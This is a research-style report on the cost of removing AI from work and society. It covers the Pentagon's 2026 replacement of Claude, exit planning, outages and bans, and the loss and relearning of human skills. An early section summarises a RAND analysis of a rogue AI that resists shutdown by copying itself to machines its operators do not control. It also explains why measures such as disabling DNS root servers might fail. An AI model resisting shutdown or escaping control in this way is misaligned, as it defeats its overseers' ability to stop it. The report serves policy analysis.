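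This is less worrying for now because the most capable models need far more computing power than home computers have. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, in about two and a half years a training job that takes 16 H100 chips today would take only one. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so an ordinary home computer could run the same job a year or two after that.

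This is why the proposed treaty would restrict research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers effectively, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. But the research restrictions would have to last as long as the treaty, and research is harder to monitor than data centers.

### Extreme measures against a rogue AI

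A capable AI system might also resist shutdown, for example by copying itself to machines that its operators do not control. Vermeer (2025) considered an extreme case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread around the world, or was about to, and posed an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examined three measures that the United States might conceivably take alone and at short notice.

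The most destructive way to switch off an AI would be to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics. One explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100. The AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold and large data centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid would be much more exposed, so the attack could deprive people of power and communications while leaving the AI able to restore itself from backups. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

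Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but it has no single off switch. One approach would be to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations operate these servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most look-ups would probably fail after a day, but an AI that had stored the numerical addresses would not need the directory. Cutting the physical connections would be harder still, because networks join at more than 1,000 exchange points and also connect through hundreds of undersea cables, satellites and private links.

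A successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and coordinate that work without the internet. Meanwhile, the shutdown could disrupt payments, traffic control and public safety services.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other software against the rogue AI. Self-copying programs could use up the computing power it needs, or another AI could find and delete it. He considers this more likely to work than the other measures, but still highly speculative. An AI strong enough to defeat the rogue one might also escape human control.

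Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, and that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis and, above all, prevent one. His study is a preliminary analysis based on published engineering research, and nobody can test most of its assumptions safely. It leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better if authorities knew where the AI was running. His pessimism therefore applies to an AI that has already spread, not to a model on a company's own servers.

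Finding the right target could take much longer than switching it off. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American officials advising the president. They found that they needed to work out who was responsible for the attack before they could shape an international response. Planning in advance could settle who has the authority to disconnect a site and which services need protection when its power goes off, though it would not remove the uncertainty about who was responsible.

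## What does it take to remove AI from work that depends on it?

When an organisation switches off an AI system, someone or something else has to take over the work. The best-documented attempt so far began in 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff and contractors to remove every product made by the AI company Anthropic, chiefly its Claude models. The removal took about seven months, and the department kept using AI throughout.

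### The Pentagon removes Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave agencies like the Department of Defense six months to phase it out.

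Several civilian agencies removed Claude within days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it the day the president ordered agencies to stop using it, and the Treasury's staff had lost access by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it was still working out what relied on Claude. When employees use a model mainly as a chatbot, an administrator can block it and they can keep working with another tool or without one.

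The armed forces had built Claude into other systems. According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, Anthropic was then the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the military was using Claude in the war on Iran, mainly to sift intelligence reports. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. (The district court dates her memo to 5 March.) Contractors also had 180 days to stop using it on defence work.

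Davies could let a unit keep using Claude after the six-month ramp-down if the work was critical to national security and "no viable alternative" existed, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The unit would have to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's original six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, and Davies's 180-day deadline on 2 September. A second memo, dated 2 April, restarted the count and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force issued its own order only on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove the products by 1 September.

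Even the list was hard to make, because software companies buy parts of their products from one another. A contractor may not know that an application it has used for years passes its text to Claude, so it would not know to remove the model.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He spoke 188 days after the first memo, so the department would have missed its earlier deadline. Michael did not say what the 90% was a share of. If the last tenth included the systems that were hardest to separate from Claude, more than a tenth of the effort may have remained.

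On 11 October, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, said on television that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

### When did Claude leave Maven?

Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse data and plan strikes, and Claude was part of it. Accounts of when Claude was removed are hard to reconcile. In March, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described a move away from Claude that had not yet begun, in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that replacements were still being tested. By September, Michael was talking about Maven's move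 as if it had happened some time before.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March | Stanley, in Bloomberg | It will take more than a month to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in Iran operations |
| 8 June | Tech Times | The department is testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models to replace Claude across classified systems |
| 10 September | Michael, in Vincent | All the Maven and Palantir work moved "months ago" |
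| 11 October | Sankar, in Stan | Claude has already been replaced |

All four could be true. If Stanley was right, the move began no earlier than late April, and "months ago" in September suggests it began no later than July. The June report narrows that range only if the models being tested were meant for Maven, and they could have been meant for other classified systems.

The claim of no operational impact deserves more caution. Sankar's company sells the system, and he credited its commercial growth to customers' ability to switch models. Michael, defending his own department's decision, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Neither man gave figures for errors or delays. A convincing test would count what analysts miss when they use each model to review the same set of past intelligence reports.

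Even so, a smooth transition is plausible, because the Pentagon could keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had deployed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also repeatedly offered to help with the transition. A customer whose model runs on the supplier's servers is in a weaker position, because an angry or bankrupt supplier can end the service before a replacement is ready.

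The courts disagreed about whether the department had acted lawfully. On 27 August the district court found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under a different law. The majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for treating Claude's continued integration as a security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the 2–1 majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. A model trained to refuse certain tasks can do so without any contact with its developer, so this worry applies even if Anthropic has no remote off switch.

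On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. But winning the case would not put Claude back into Maven. The district judge who ruled for Anthropic also accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier, and engineers would have to repeat much of the work to switch back.

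### A new supplier for the same function

In Claude's place, the Pentagon has turned to Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it also runs some open-weight models, including Nemotron from the chip company Nvidia. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever one thought of the dispute, and that the department's first aim was to have several. Defence start-ups made similar changes on a smaller scale. In Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, an investor describes ten companies in his fund's portfolio that were replacing Claude with another service for defence work.

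So the department changed suppliers but kept using AI. In Verbruggen's terms, Claude was highly substitutable, because several companies sold models that could do a similar job. We can infer little from this about whether the Pentagon could do the same work without AI.

Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. At the old rate, producing a new plan of that size every day would take 14 teams working in overlap, or 700 planners. Sankar has a commercial interest in the technology, and it may save less labor than he claims. But Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral also quoted by CBS News, put the pace in Iran at roughly a thousand potential targets a day.

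Without AI, the military would be more likely to strike fewer targets than to hire hundreds of planners. Slower planning leaves more time to check what is at each target, so whether striking fewer would be a loss is a moral and political question as well as a technical one.

The Pentagon is also retiring its older alternatives to Maven. Its AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. Each retirement leaves the department with one fewer system to go back to if Maven fails. An organisation can therefore become more dependent on AI even as it becomes less dependent on any one AI company.

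Changing supplier also takes work for ordinary companies. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at organisations with at least 100 employees. In the previous 12 months, 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model in a working system and kept the application around it. Of these respondents, 70% said the swap took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it was close to changing settings. Some companies had to rework the application or return to the old model.

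These figures probably understate how hard a swap is for companies in general, because they cover only companies that made one. Companies that expected a very hard swap may have put it off.

### How the cost of leaving builds up

An organisation that starts using AI changes many other things to fit it, and each change makes the AI harder to remove. If the organisation switches to a new supplier, it can keep some of these changes, but if it gives up AI altogether, it has to undo most of them.

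| What has built up | Changing supplier | Giving up AI |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to databases and other software | Engineers adapt them | Engineers remove them and give people another way to reach the data |
| Instructions and tests written for one model | Engineers revise them | Nobody needs them |
| Procedures that assume AI's speed | Mostly unchanged | Managers rewrite them |
| Staff trained to work with AI | Some retraining | Hiring, and much longer training |
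| Code that AI wrote | The new model can maintain it | People have to learn to maintain it |
| Long computing contracts | Often still useful | Still payable, on top of new wages |

Swapping one AI model for another takes weeks, probably in large part because the model is connected to other systems. An AI agent that approves refunds, for example, needs access to the payment system, a format for its requests and a rule for handling uncertain cases. A different model may format its requests slightly differently, and the payment system may reject them. Engineers have to find such failures before customers encounter them.

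Much of an AI system's value also comes from these connections. One American official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, for not allowing agents or access to an email inbox. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that even a good model can be a poor replacement if it isn't connected to other systems.

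Procedures matter more when an organisation gives up AI than when it switches to a new model. Suppose an insurer starts promising decisions on claims within an hour because its AI can read a file in seconds. The insurer can keep that promise with a new model, but human assessors can't work that fast. Before returning the work to them, it has to change its advertising, its contracts and perhaps its prices.

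AI-written code keeps running after the model is removed, because it is ordinary software. But it is hard to change if none of the staff has ever read it. A ban on an AI supplier's products also raises the question of whether they include code its models wrote. The district court noted that defence contractors supply products created with Anthropic's technology "to various degrees". Searching for connections to Claude would not find code that Claude wrote years earlier, and rewriting that code would be expensive and would not obviously improve security.

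A company that has agreed to pay for three years of computing owes the money whether or not it keeps using AI, so the fee isn't strictly a cost of removing AI. But if the company returns the work to people during that time, it pays for both the computing and their wages, unless it can resell the computing. A manager whose budget has to cover both may well wait until the contract ends.

### Companies that returned work to people

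Some companies have gone further than changing supplier. The best-known is Klarna, which started hiring people again but kept its AI assistant. In late 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from the original 700. Klarna had changed its policy, mostly by letting customers talk to a person if they wanted to, but this doesn't show that it could run its customer service without AI.

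The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course faster. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, admitted it had not considered everything relevant, and let the 45 workers keep their jobs if they wished.

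This reversal was easy because the bank had hardly begun. The workers were still employed and knew the job, so the bank didn't have to recruit or train anyone. A year later, many would have found other work. The union also mattered because its members on the phones could contradict the bank's figures.

In July 2024, McDonald's removed an AI order-taking system from the drive-throughs of more than 100 American restaurants. The company had been testing the system with IBM since 2021, and customers had posted videos of its absurd mistakes. The restaurants could return to human order-takers immediately because crews had never stopped taking orders at the counter. McDonald's gave up only this system, and said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

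In all three cases the company still had people who could do the work, or could easily hire them. The cases are much weaker evidence about firms that automated whole departments long ago.

Reported reversals are also a skewed sample. Journalists write about embarrassing ones, while a company that quietly stops using a chatbot may never announce it. A company that regrets automating but can't afford to go back has even less reason to say so. In a 2025 survey of business leaders by Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, 39% said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of these, 55% said they had made wrong decisions about those redundancies, but nobody seems to have counted how many hired people back.

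### Outages and bans

Outages show what happens when people lose AI without choosing to give it up. Cheng, Lin and Zhao, in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, compared trading in American shares during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, especially for companies that had just released news. Some investors probably traded less because they could not use ChatGPT to interpret the news.

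An outage of a few hours can exaggerate the disruption a planned removal would cause, since nobody has had time to prepare. It can also hide problems that would appear later, because people can postpone work until the service returns and have no time to forget how to do it themselves. The trading result shows that people had come to rely on ChatGPT, but not what they would do in a month without it.

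Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted about four weeks. At the end of March 2023 the country's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy information and an age check.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy lost access to ChatGPT, then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet restrictions also rose, so part of the recovery may have come from programmers who regained access.

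Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), complicates this result. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, they found that less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on bad suggestions from ChatGPT. The two studies used different samples and measures, and they don't provide a single estimate of the effect of losing AI.

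Neither is a good guide to what a ban would do today. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, it had been public for only four months, and almost nobody had rebuilt a workplace around it. Italian programmers lost an assistant that wrote snippets of code, while a programmer who now supervises several agents would lose something closer to a team and might be responsible for code that no person has read.

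The ban shows how hard it is to remove a tool from people who still want it. The regulator could stop the official service, but a determined programmer could still reach it through a connection in another country. An employer has more power over its own computers, but staff can still use AI on their phones. If workers secretly keep using it, managers may conclude that the organisation can do without AI when it can't.

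### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

Replacing hardware can be far slower than replacing a model. In March 2020 the United States passed a law to pay smaller telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE, which officials regarded as a spying risk. People often call the programme "rip and replace". As with Claude, the aim was to replace the technology without losing what it did, so rural customers were supposed to be able to keep making calls while engineers changed the equipment on the towers.

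Congress provided $1.9 billion. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, later found that companies' approved costs came to $4.98 billion across 126 applications, or about $40 million each. With the money available, it could cover only 39.5% of each company's costs. Some companies warned that they might have to leave the work unfinished or shut down parts of their networks. Congress authorised the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than four and a half years after it passed the law.

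Much of the delay came from the shortage of money, but replacing hardware is also slow. Crews have to climb towers, new antennas may need stronger masts, and winter can stop work in remote areas. A rural network has to keep handling emergency calls throughout the change, and old and new equipment may have to run side by side so that customers do not lose service. By contrast, an engineer can test a replacement AI model overnight on copied data.

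Removing AI will have similar costs where companies have built it into objects. Replacing a model in a company's cloud account is much like the Pentagon's task. Replacing the AI chips in thousands of traffic cameras or factory robots would be more like the telecoms programme, particularly if the chips were designed to run only their maker's software. Buyers could reduce this cost by insisting on hardware that can run other companies' models.

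The programme also shows that an order to remove something can fail without the money to carry it out. Small companies had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and many could not afford to replace it before the government paid them.

### Exit plans

The Pentagon worked out much of its exit after ordering it, but European financial firms have to plan theirs earlier. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, covers banks, insurers and many other financial companies. It requires them to have an exit strategy for every outside digital service that supports a "critical or important function". A supplier's AI that a bank uses to detect fraud, for example, would very likely qualify.

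Under Article 28 of DORA, the firm must be able to leave its supplier without disrupting its business, breaking regulatory rules or harming its service to clients. It has to identify alternatives and write a plan for moving the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. It must also test the plan sufficiently and review it regularly. The contract must provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps working while the firm moves, similar to what Anthropic's static models unintentionally gave the Pentagon.

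DORA mostly protects firms against the failure of a supplier. "In-house" can mean that the bank runs a different AI model on its own computers, so a bank could satisfy the rule without employing anyone who can investigate fraud unaided. The rule is sensible for one bank leaving one supplier, but it helps less if regulators find a fault common to all leading models, or if every bank needs the same alternative supplier at the same time.

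There is little evidence yet that such plans work when firms use them. DORA is recent, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a large European bank using its plan to leave a major AI supplier. A tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through a departure, can reveal problems such as outdated contact details, but not whether the second supplier's model catches as much fraud as the first.

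An older British case gives reason for doubt. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from systems it rented from Lloyds, its former parent, to a platform that its new owner, Sabadell, had developed. TSB had spent years preparing. The data moved successfully, but the new platform immediately began to fail, and up to 1.9 million customers could not access their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December. Regulators later fined it £48.65 million, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

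Although TSB's exit involved no AI and was much larger than most changes of model, it illustrates a weakness that any exit plan could have. TSB could show that every account had arrived, which is relatively easy to check, but the accounts were of little use while customers could not reach them. Similarly, an AI exit plan that tests only whether data can move to another supplier would not show whether people could use the service after the move.

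A better test is to use the alternative for real work. A bank could send a tenth of its suspicious payments to the second supplier's model for a week and compare the results. To find out whether it could do without AI, it could give another sample to human investigators and measure how many cases they finish and how many frauds they miss. These tests would cost money every year, and managers under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to skip them. But the tests would give the bank a current estimate of its revoking cost before it had to pay.

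## Can skills lost to AI be relearned?

A bank can hand its fraud cases back to human investigators only if some people can still investigate fraud. An investigator who once did the work well may be out of practice. A younger colleague may never have learned it, because AI was already handling the cases that beginners used to practise on. Or the last people who could teach the work may have retired.

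A lost skill is harder to relearn when there is less of it left to build on. An investigator who is out of practice still has much of what her training gave her and mainly needs time on real cases. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, calls this deskilling and describes restoring the lost practice as a remedy that is simple in principle. This loss is also the easiest to notice, because her results used to be better. A younger colleague who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare with, and needs a teacher and a supply of beginners' cases. If no teachers are left, someone has to work the skill out again from whatever remains or bring it in from elsewhere.

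### Experts who are out of practice

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths called adenomas, some of which turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI system for spotting polyps. The system ran only on some dates, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. In the three months before it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 19 doctors had been in the job for an average of almost 28 years.

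The fall was statistically significant, even after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. But it may not have been a loss of skill. After Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The largest falls came at the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, so part of the change may have been chance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which collects the published objections, adds that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

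Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, compared with 28.4% before it was introduced, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the AI did not make up for the skill the doctors had lost, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have lost concentration rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less focused and feel less responsible when it is off. That habit might disappear within days of permanently removing the AI, while relearning to recognise a flat adenoma might take months. The study doesn't show which they lost, because it ended with the AI still in use.

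*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, uses the country's endoscopy registry to study how AI affects the share of examinations in which doctors find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Its stated question also concerns the effects of using AI, not recovery after AI is gone.

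No study seems to have taken AI away from experienced professionals and tracked how quickly their skill came back. Several experiments from 2026 test people without AI soon after they have used it, so they measure what people lose at first but end before anyone could recover.

Older research on memory gives some reason for optimism. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of nonsense syllables and later measured how much less work he needed to relearn them. After a day he saved about a third of the original effort, and after a month about a fifth. Memory of meaningful material lasts much longer. In 1984 Harry Bahrick tested 733 people who had studied Spanish in the previous 50 years. Their knowledge declined for three to six years and then hardly changed for decades.

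Newly learned skills fade a good deal. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled earlier experiments in *Factors that influence skill decay and retention*. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than roughly 92% of people had at the end of training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones.

An expert returning after several years might therefore do badly in the first week but still need much less retraining than a newcomer. No one knows how much less, because experiments with lists of nonsense syllables can't be used to estimate how long an endoscopist would need to retrain.

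### Beginners who never learn

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers did two short tasks using a Python library that was new to all of them. A random half could use an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper reports 17%). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

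Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who just pasted in the AI's code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took two and a half minutes longer. Two others let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been better learners to begin with. The quiz also came straight after a session of at most 35 minutes. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require even less of the user than a chatbot does.

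Other short experiments have had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people had 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading. Once the help ended, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, found no harm after AI was removed, and a gain of 0.171 standard deviations among less educated participants.

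The design of the tool may explain part of the disagreement. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a high-school mathematics experiment in which unrestricted AI lowered students' later unaided scores. A version that guided students without doing the work for them largely avoided this. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback that led people to ask the AI for fewer answers brought their unaided scores close to, but not above, those of people who had worked without AI.

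Employers may find it hard to tell which beginners have learned anything. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Afterwards, those who had asked solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute unaided, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the two groups may have differed from the start. But the AI users' scores with help also overstated what they could do alone, so a manager who saw only AI-assisted work would not discover the gap until the AI was unavailable.

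The people in these experiments all got to do the task, but many beginners may no longer get that chance. A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–19 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report's researchers say that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

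The researchers say AI may explain part of the gap, but so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The size of the gap also depends on which years set the trend and which industries count. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, the institute's chief economist, Levanon, had earlier estimated it at about 3 million jobs, using growth from 2015 to 2019 as the trend. Job advertisements provide more direct evidence on beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was a modest 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, and in the wider economy it barely changed.

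Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that routine junior work was an unlabelled form of training. When a law firm paid a graduate to check contracts, it was also training someone who, ten years later, was a partner who could recognise a bad one. If AI checks contracts more cheaply, the firm has to pay for that training separately or go without. Some junior jobs survive but have changed so that beginners can't get them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization'*, reports the accounting firm PwC's finding that employers now ask for more in entry-level roles.

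Graduates whom nobody hires miss the practice whether AI or high interest rates are to blame, but the cause affects whether hiring is likely to recover. If interest rates are the main cause, hiring should pick up when they fall, and the profession will have a smaller generation of trained people rather than lose one entirely.

### How many teachers does a recovery need?

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example needs 400 caseworkers, and this time its new staff teach as well as its veterans. Each expert trains three people a year, who then train three more each. The number of experts quadruples every year:

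experts after *t* years = experts at the start × 4^*t*

A tenfold increase, from 40 experts to 400, takes log 10 ÷ log 4, or about 1.7 years. The last column of the table shows how long the same growth would take if each round of training lasted five years, as it might in surgery.

| Experts at the start | Increase needed | Time to 400, one-year training | Time to 400, five-year training |
|---|---|---|---|
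| 40 | 10 times | 1.7 years | 8.3 years |
| 5 | 80 times | 3.2 years | 15.8 years |
| 1 | 400 times | 4.3 years | 21.6 years |
| 0 | No multiple is enough | Never, without outside help | Never, without outside help |

If training takes a year, losing 35 of the agency's 40 experts delays its recovery by only a year and a half. Losing the other five as well makes recovery impossible without outside help. The last few experts matter far more than the rest, so counting how many a profession has lost can be misleading.

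These times are optimistic because they hold only if people who learned the job last year can teach it as well as veterans do, enough recruits want to learn, and there is real work for all of them to practise on. If a trade has only five experts left, all five may be near retirement and may never have taught anyone.

### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a similar trap with two equations. *H* is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full skill, and *D* is the share of the work that people delegate to AI:

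d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, which is 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already have some skill, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The term ε, set at 0.01, represents what education could teach people who start with no skill. The last term is forgetting, which has a rate β and increases with delegation.

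The second equation describes how people come to delegate. They hand over more work when the AI's ability, *K*, exceeds their own skill, and γ measures how strongly they respond to that difference. They also copy one another, so the equation includes *D̄*, the average amount that everyone delegates, and δ, the strength of the social pressure.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people under these rules and gradually made the AI better. Average skill stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, then fell to 0.594 at a *K* of 0.85 and 0.162 at a *K* of 0.90. They place the threshold at about 0.85, where skill drops most steeply, though other settings moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. The name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise predator and prey populations.

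The threshold depends on random variation between the simulated people, which pushes some of them into relying on AI, and the others then copy them. Without that variation, a skilled population that delegates very little stays skilled until *K* reaches 1, where AI matches full human skill. Above 1, complete dependence is the only stable outcome. Park and colleagues used exam scores to estimate *K* at 0.96 for a model released in April 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. However, exam scores overstate how well AI does a whole job, and Park and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds.

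There is little evidence yet that real professions behave this way. Park and colleagues set the forgetting rate in each of four fields from a single measurement. One was the Polish colonoscopy result, and they treated the whole fall in detection as lost skill. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries as internet use spread, but many other things changed in those schools over the same two decades. They call the threshold a hypothesis that nobody has yet observed.

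### Can a lost skill be reseeded?

In this model, a population with almost no skill recovers very slowly. If *H* has fallen to 0 and people stop using AI altogether, so that *D* is also 0, the first equation reduces to α × ε, or 0.05 × 0.01, and skill grows by only 0.0005 per unit of time. If ε were also 0, skill would never grow, as in an agency with no experts left.

But this slow start doesn't last, because people learn faster once they have some skill. In a supplement to the paper, reaching half of full skill takes about 2,000 time units, but the main text gives a recovery time of 77.8 for the same value of ε. Solving the equation gives about 92 units to reach half. The figure of 2,000 appears to come from dividing 1 by the starting speed, which assumes a constant learning speed.

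Losing the skill in the first place would not be much quicker. If people delegate everything and forget at a rate of 0.05, which is within the range that Park and colleagues tested, skill takes about 92 units to fall from 1 to 0.01. So the equations don't support their claim that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. (A time unit has no fixed length in the model anyway. It is a week for colonoscopy and a month for flying.)

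A little outside help shortens recovery considerably. If retired experts or visiting teachers bring skill back to 5% before the population starts to relearn, reaching half takes about 55 units instead of 92. With two caseworkers on loan from another country, the agency would recover in 3.8 years instead of never. Recovery is therefore near zero only where almost no skill is left to build on.

A society trying to relearn a skill can draw on records, retired experts or other countries. Records cost little to store, but they leave out the know-how that people pass on by working together. Weapons designers have had this problem too. Retired experts can supply some of that know-how for perhaps ten or twenty years. They may be rusty, but they are the most likely to relearn quickly. Another country is probably the best source, unless it has handed the same work to the same AI. If every country automates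 a profession at about the same time, they will all run short of teachers together.

At least one old skill has been relearned. The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars after satellite navigation arrived, then resumed teaching the subject in the 2015–16 academic year because officers worried about attacks on GPS. By then, some of its officers had trained without it. But the country still had teachers and people who used the skill at sea, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. Its students need it to pass a licensing exam.

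In the enrichment model, full dependence on AI is stable as long as the AI remains available, so a few newly trained experts would start delegating to it and forget what they had learned. A government that brings in teachers therefore also has to reserve some work for their students to do without AI.

### Practice without AI

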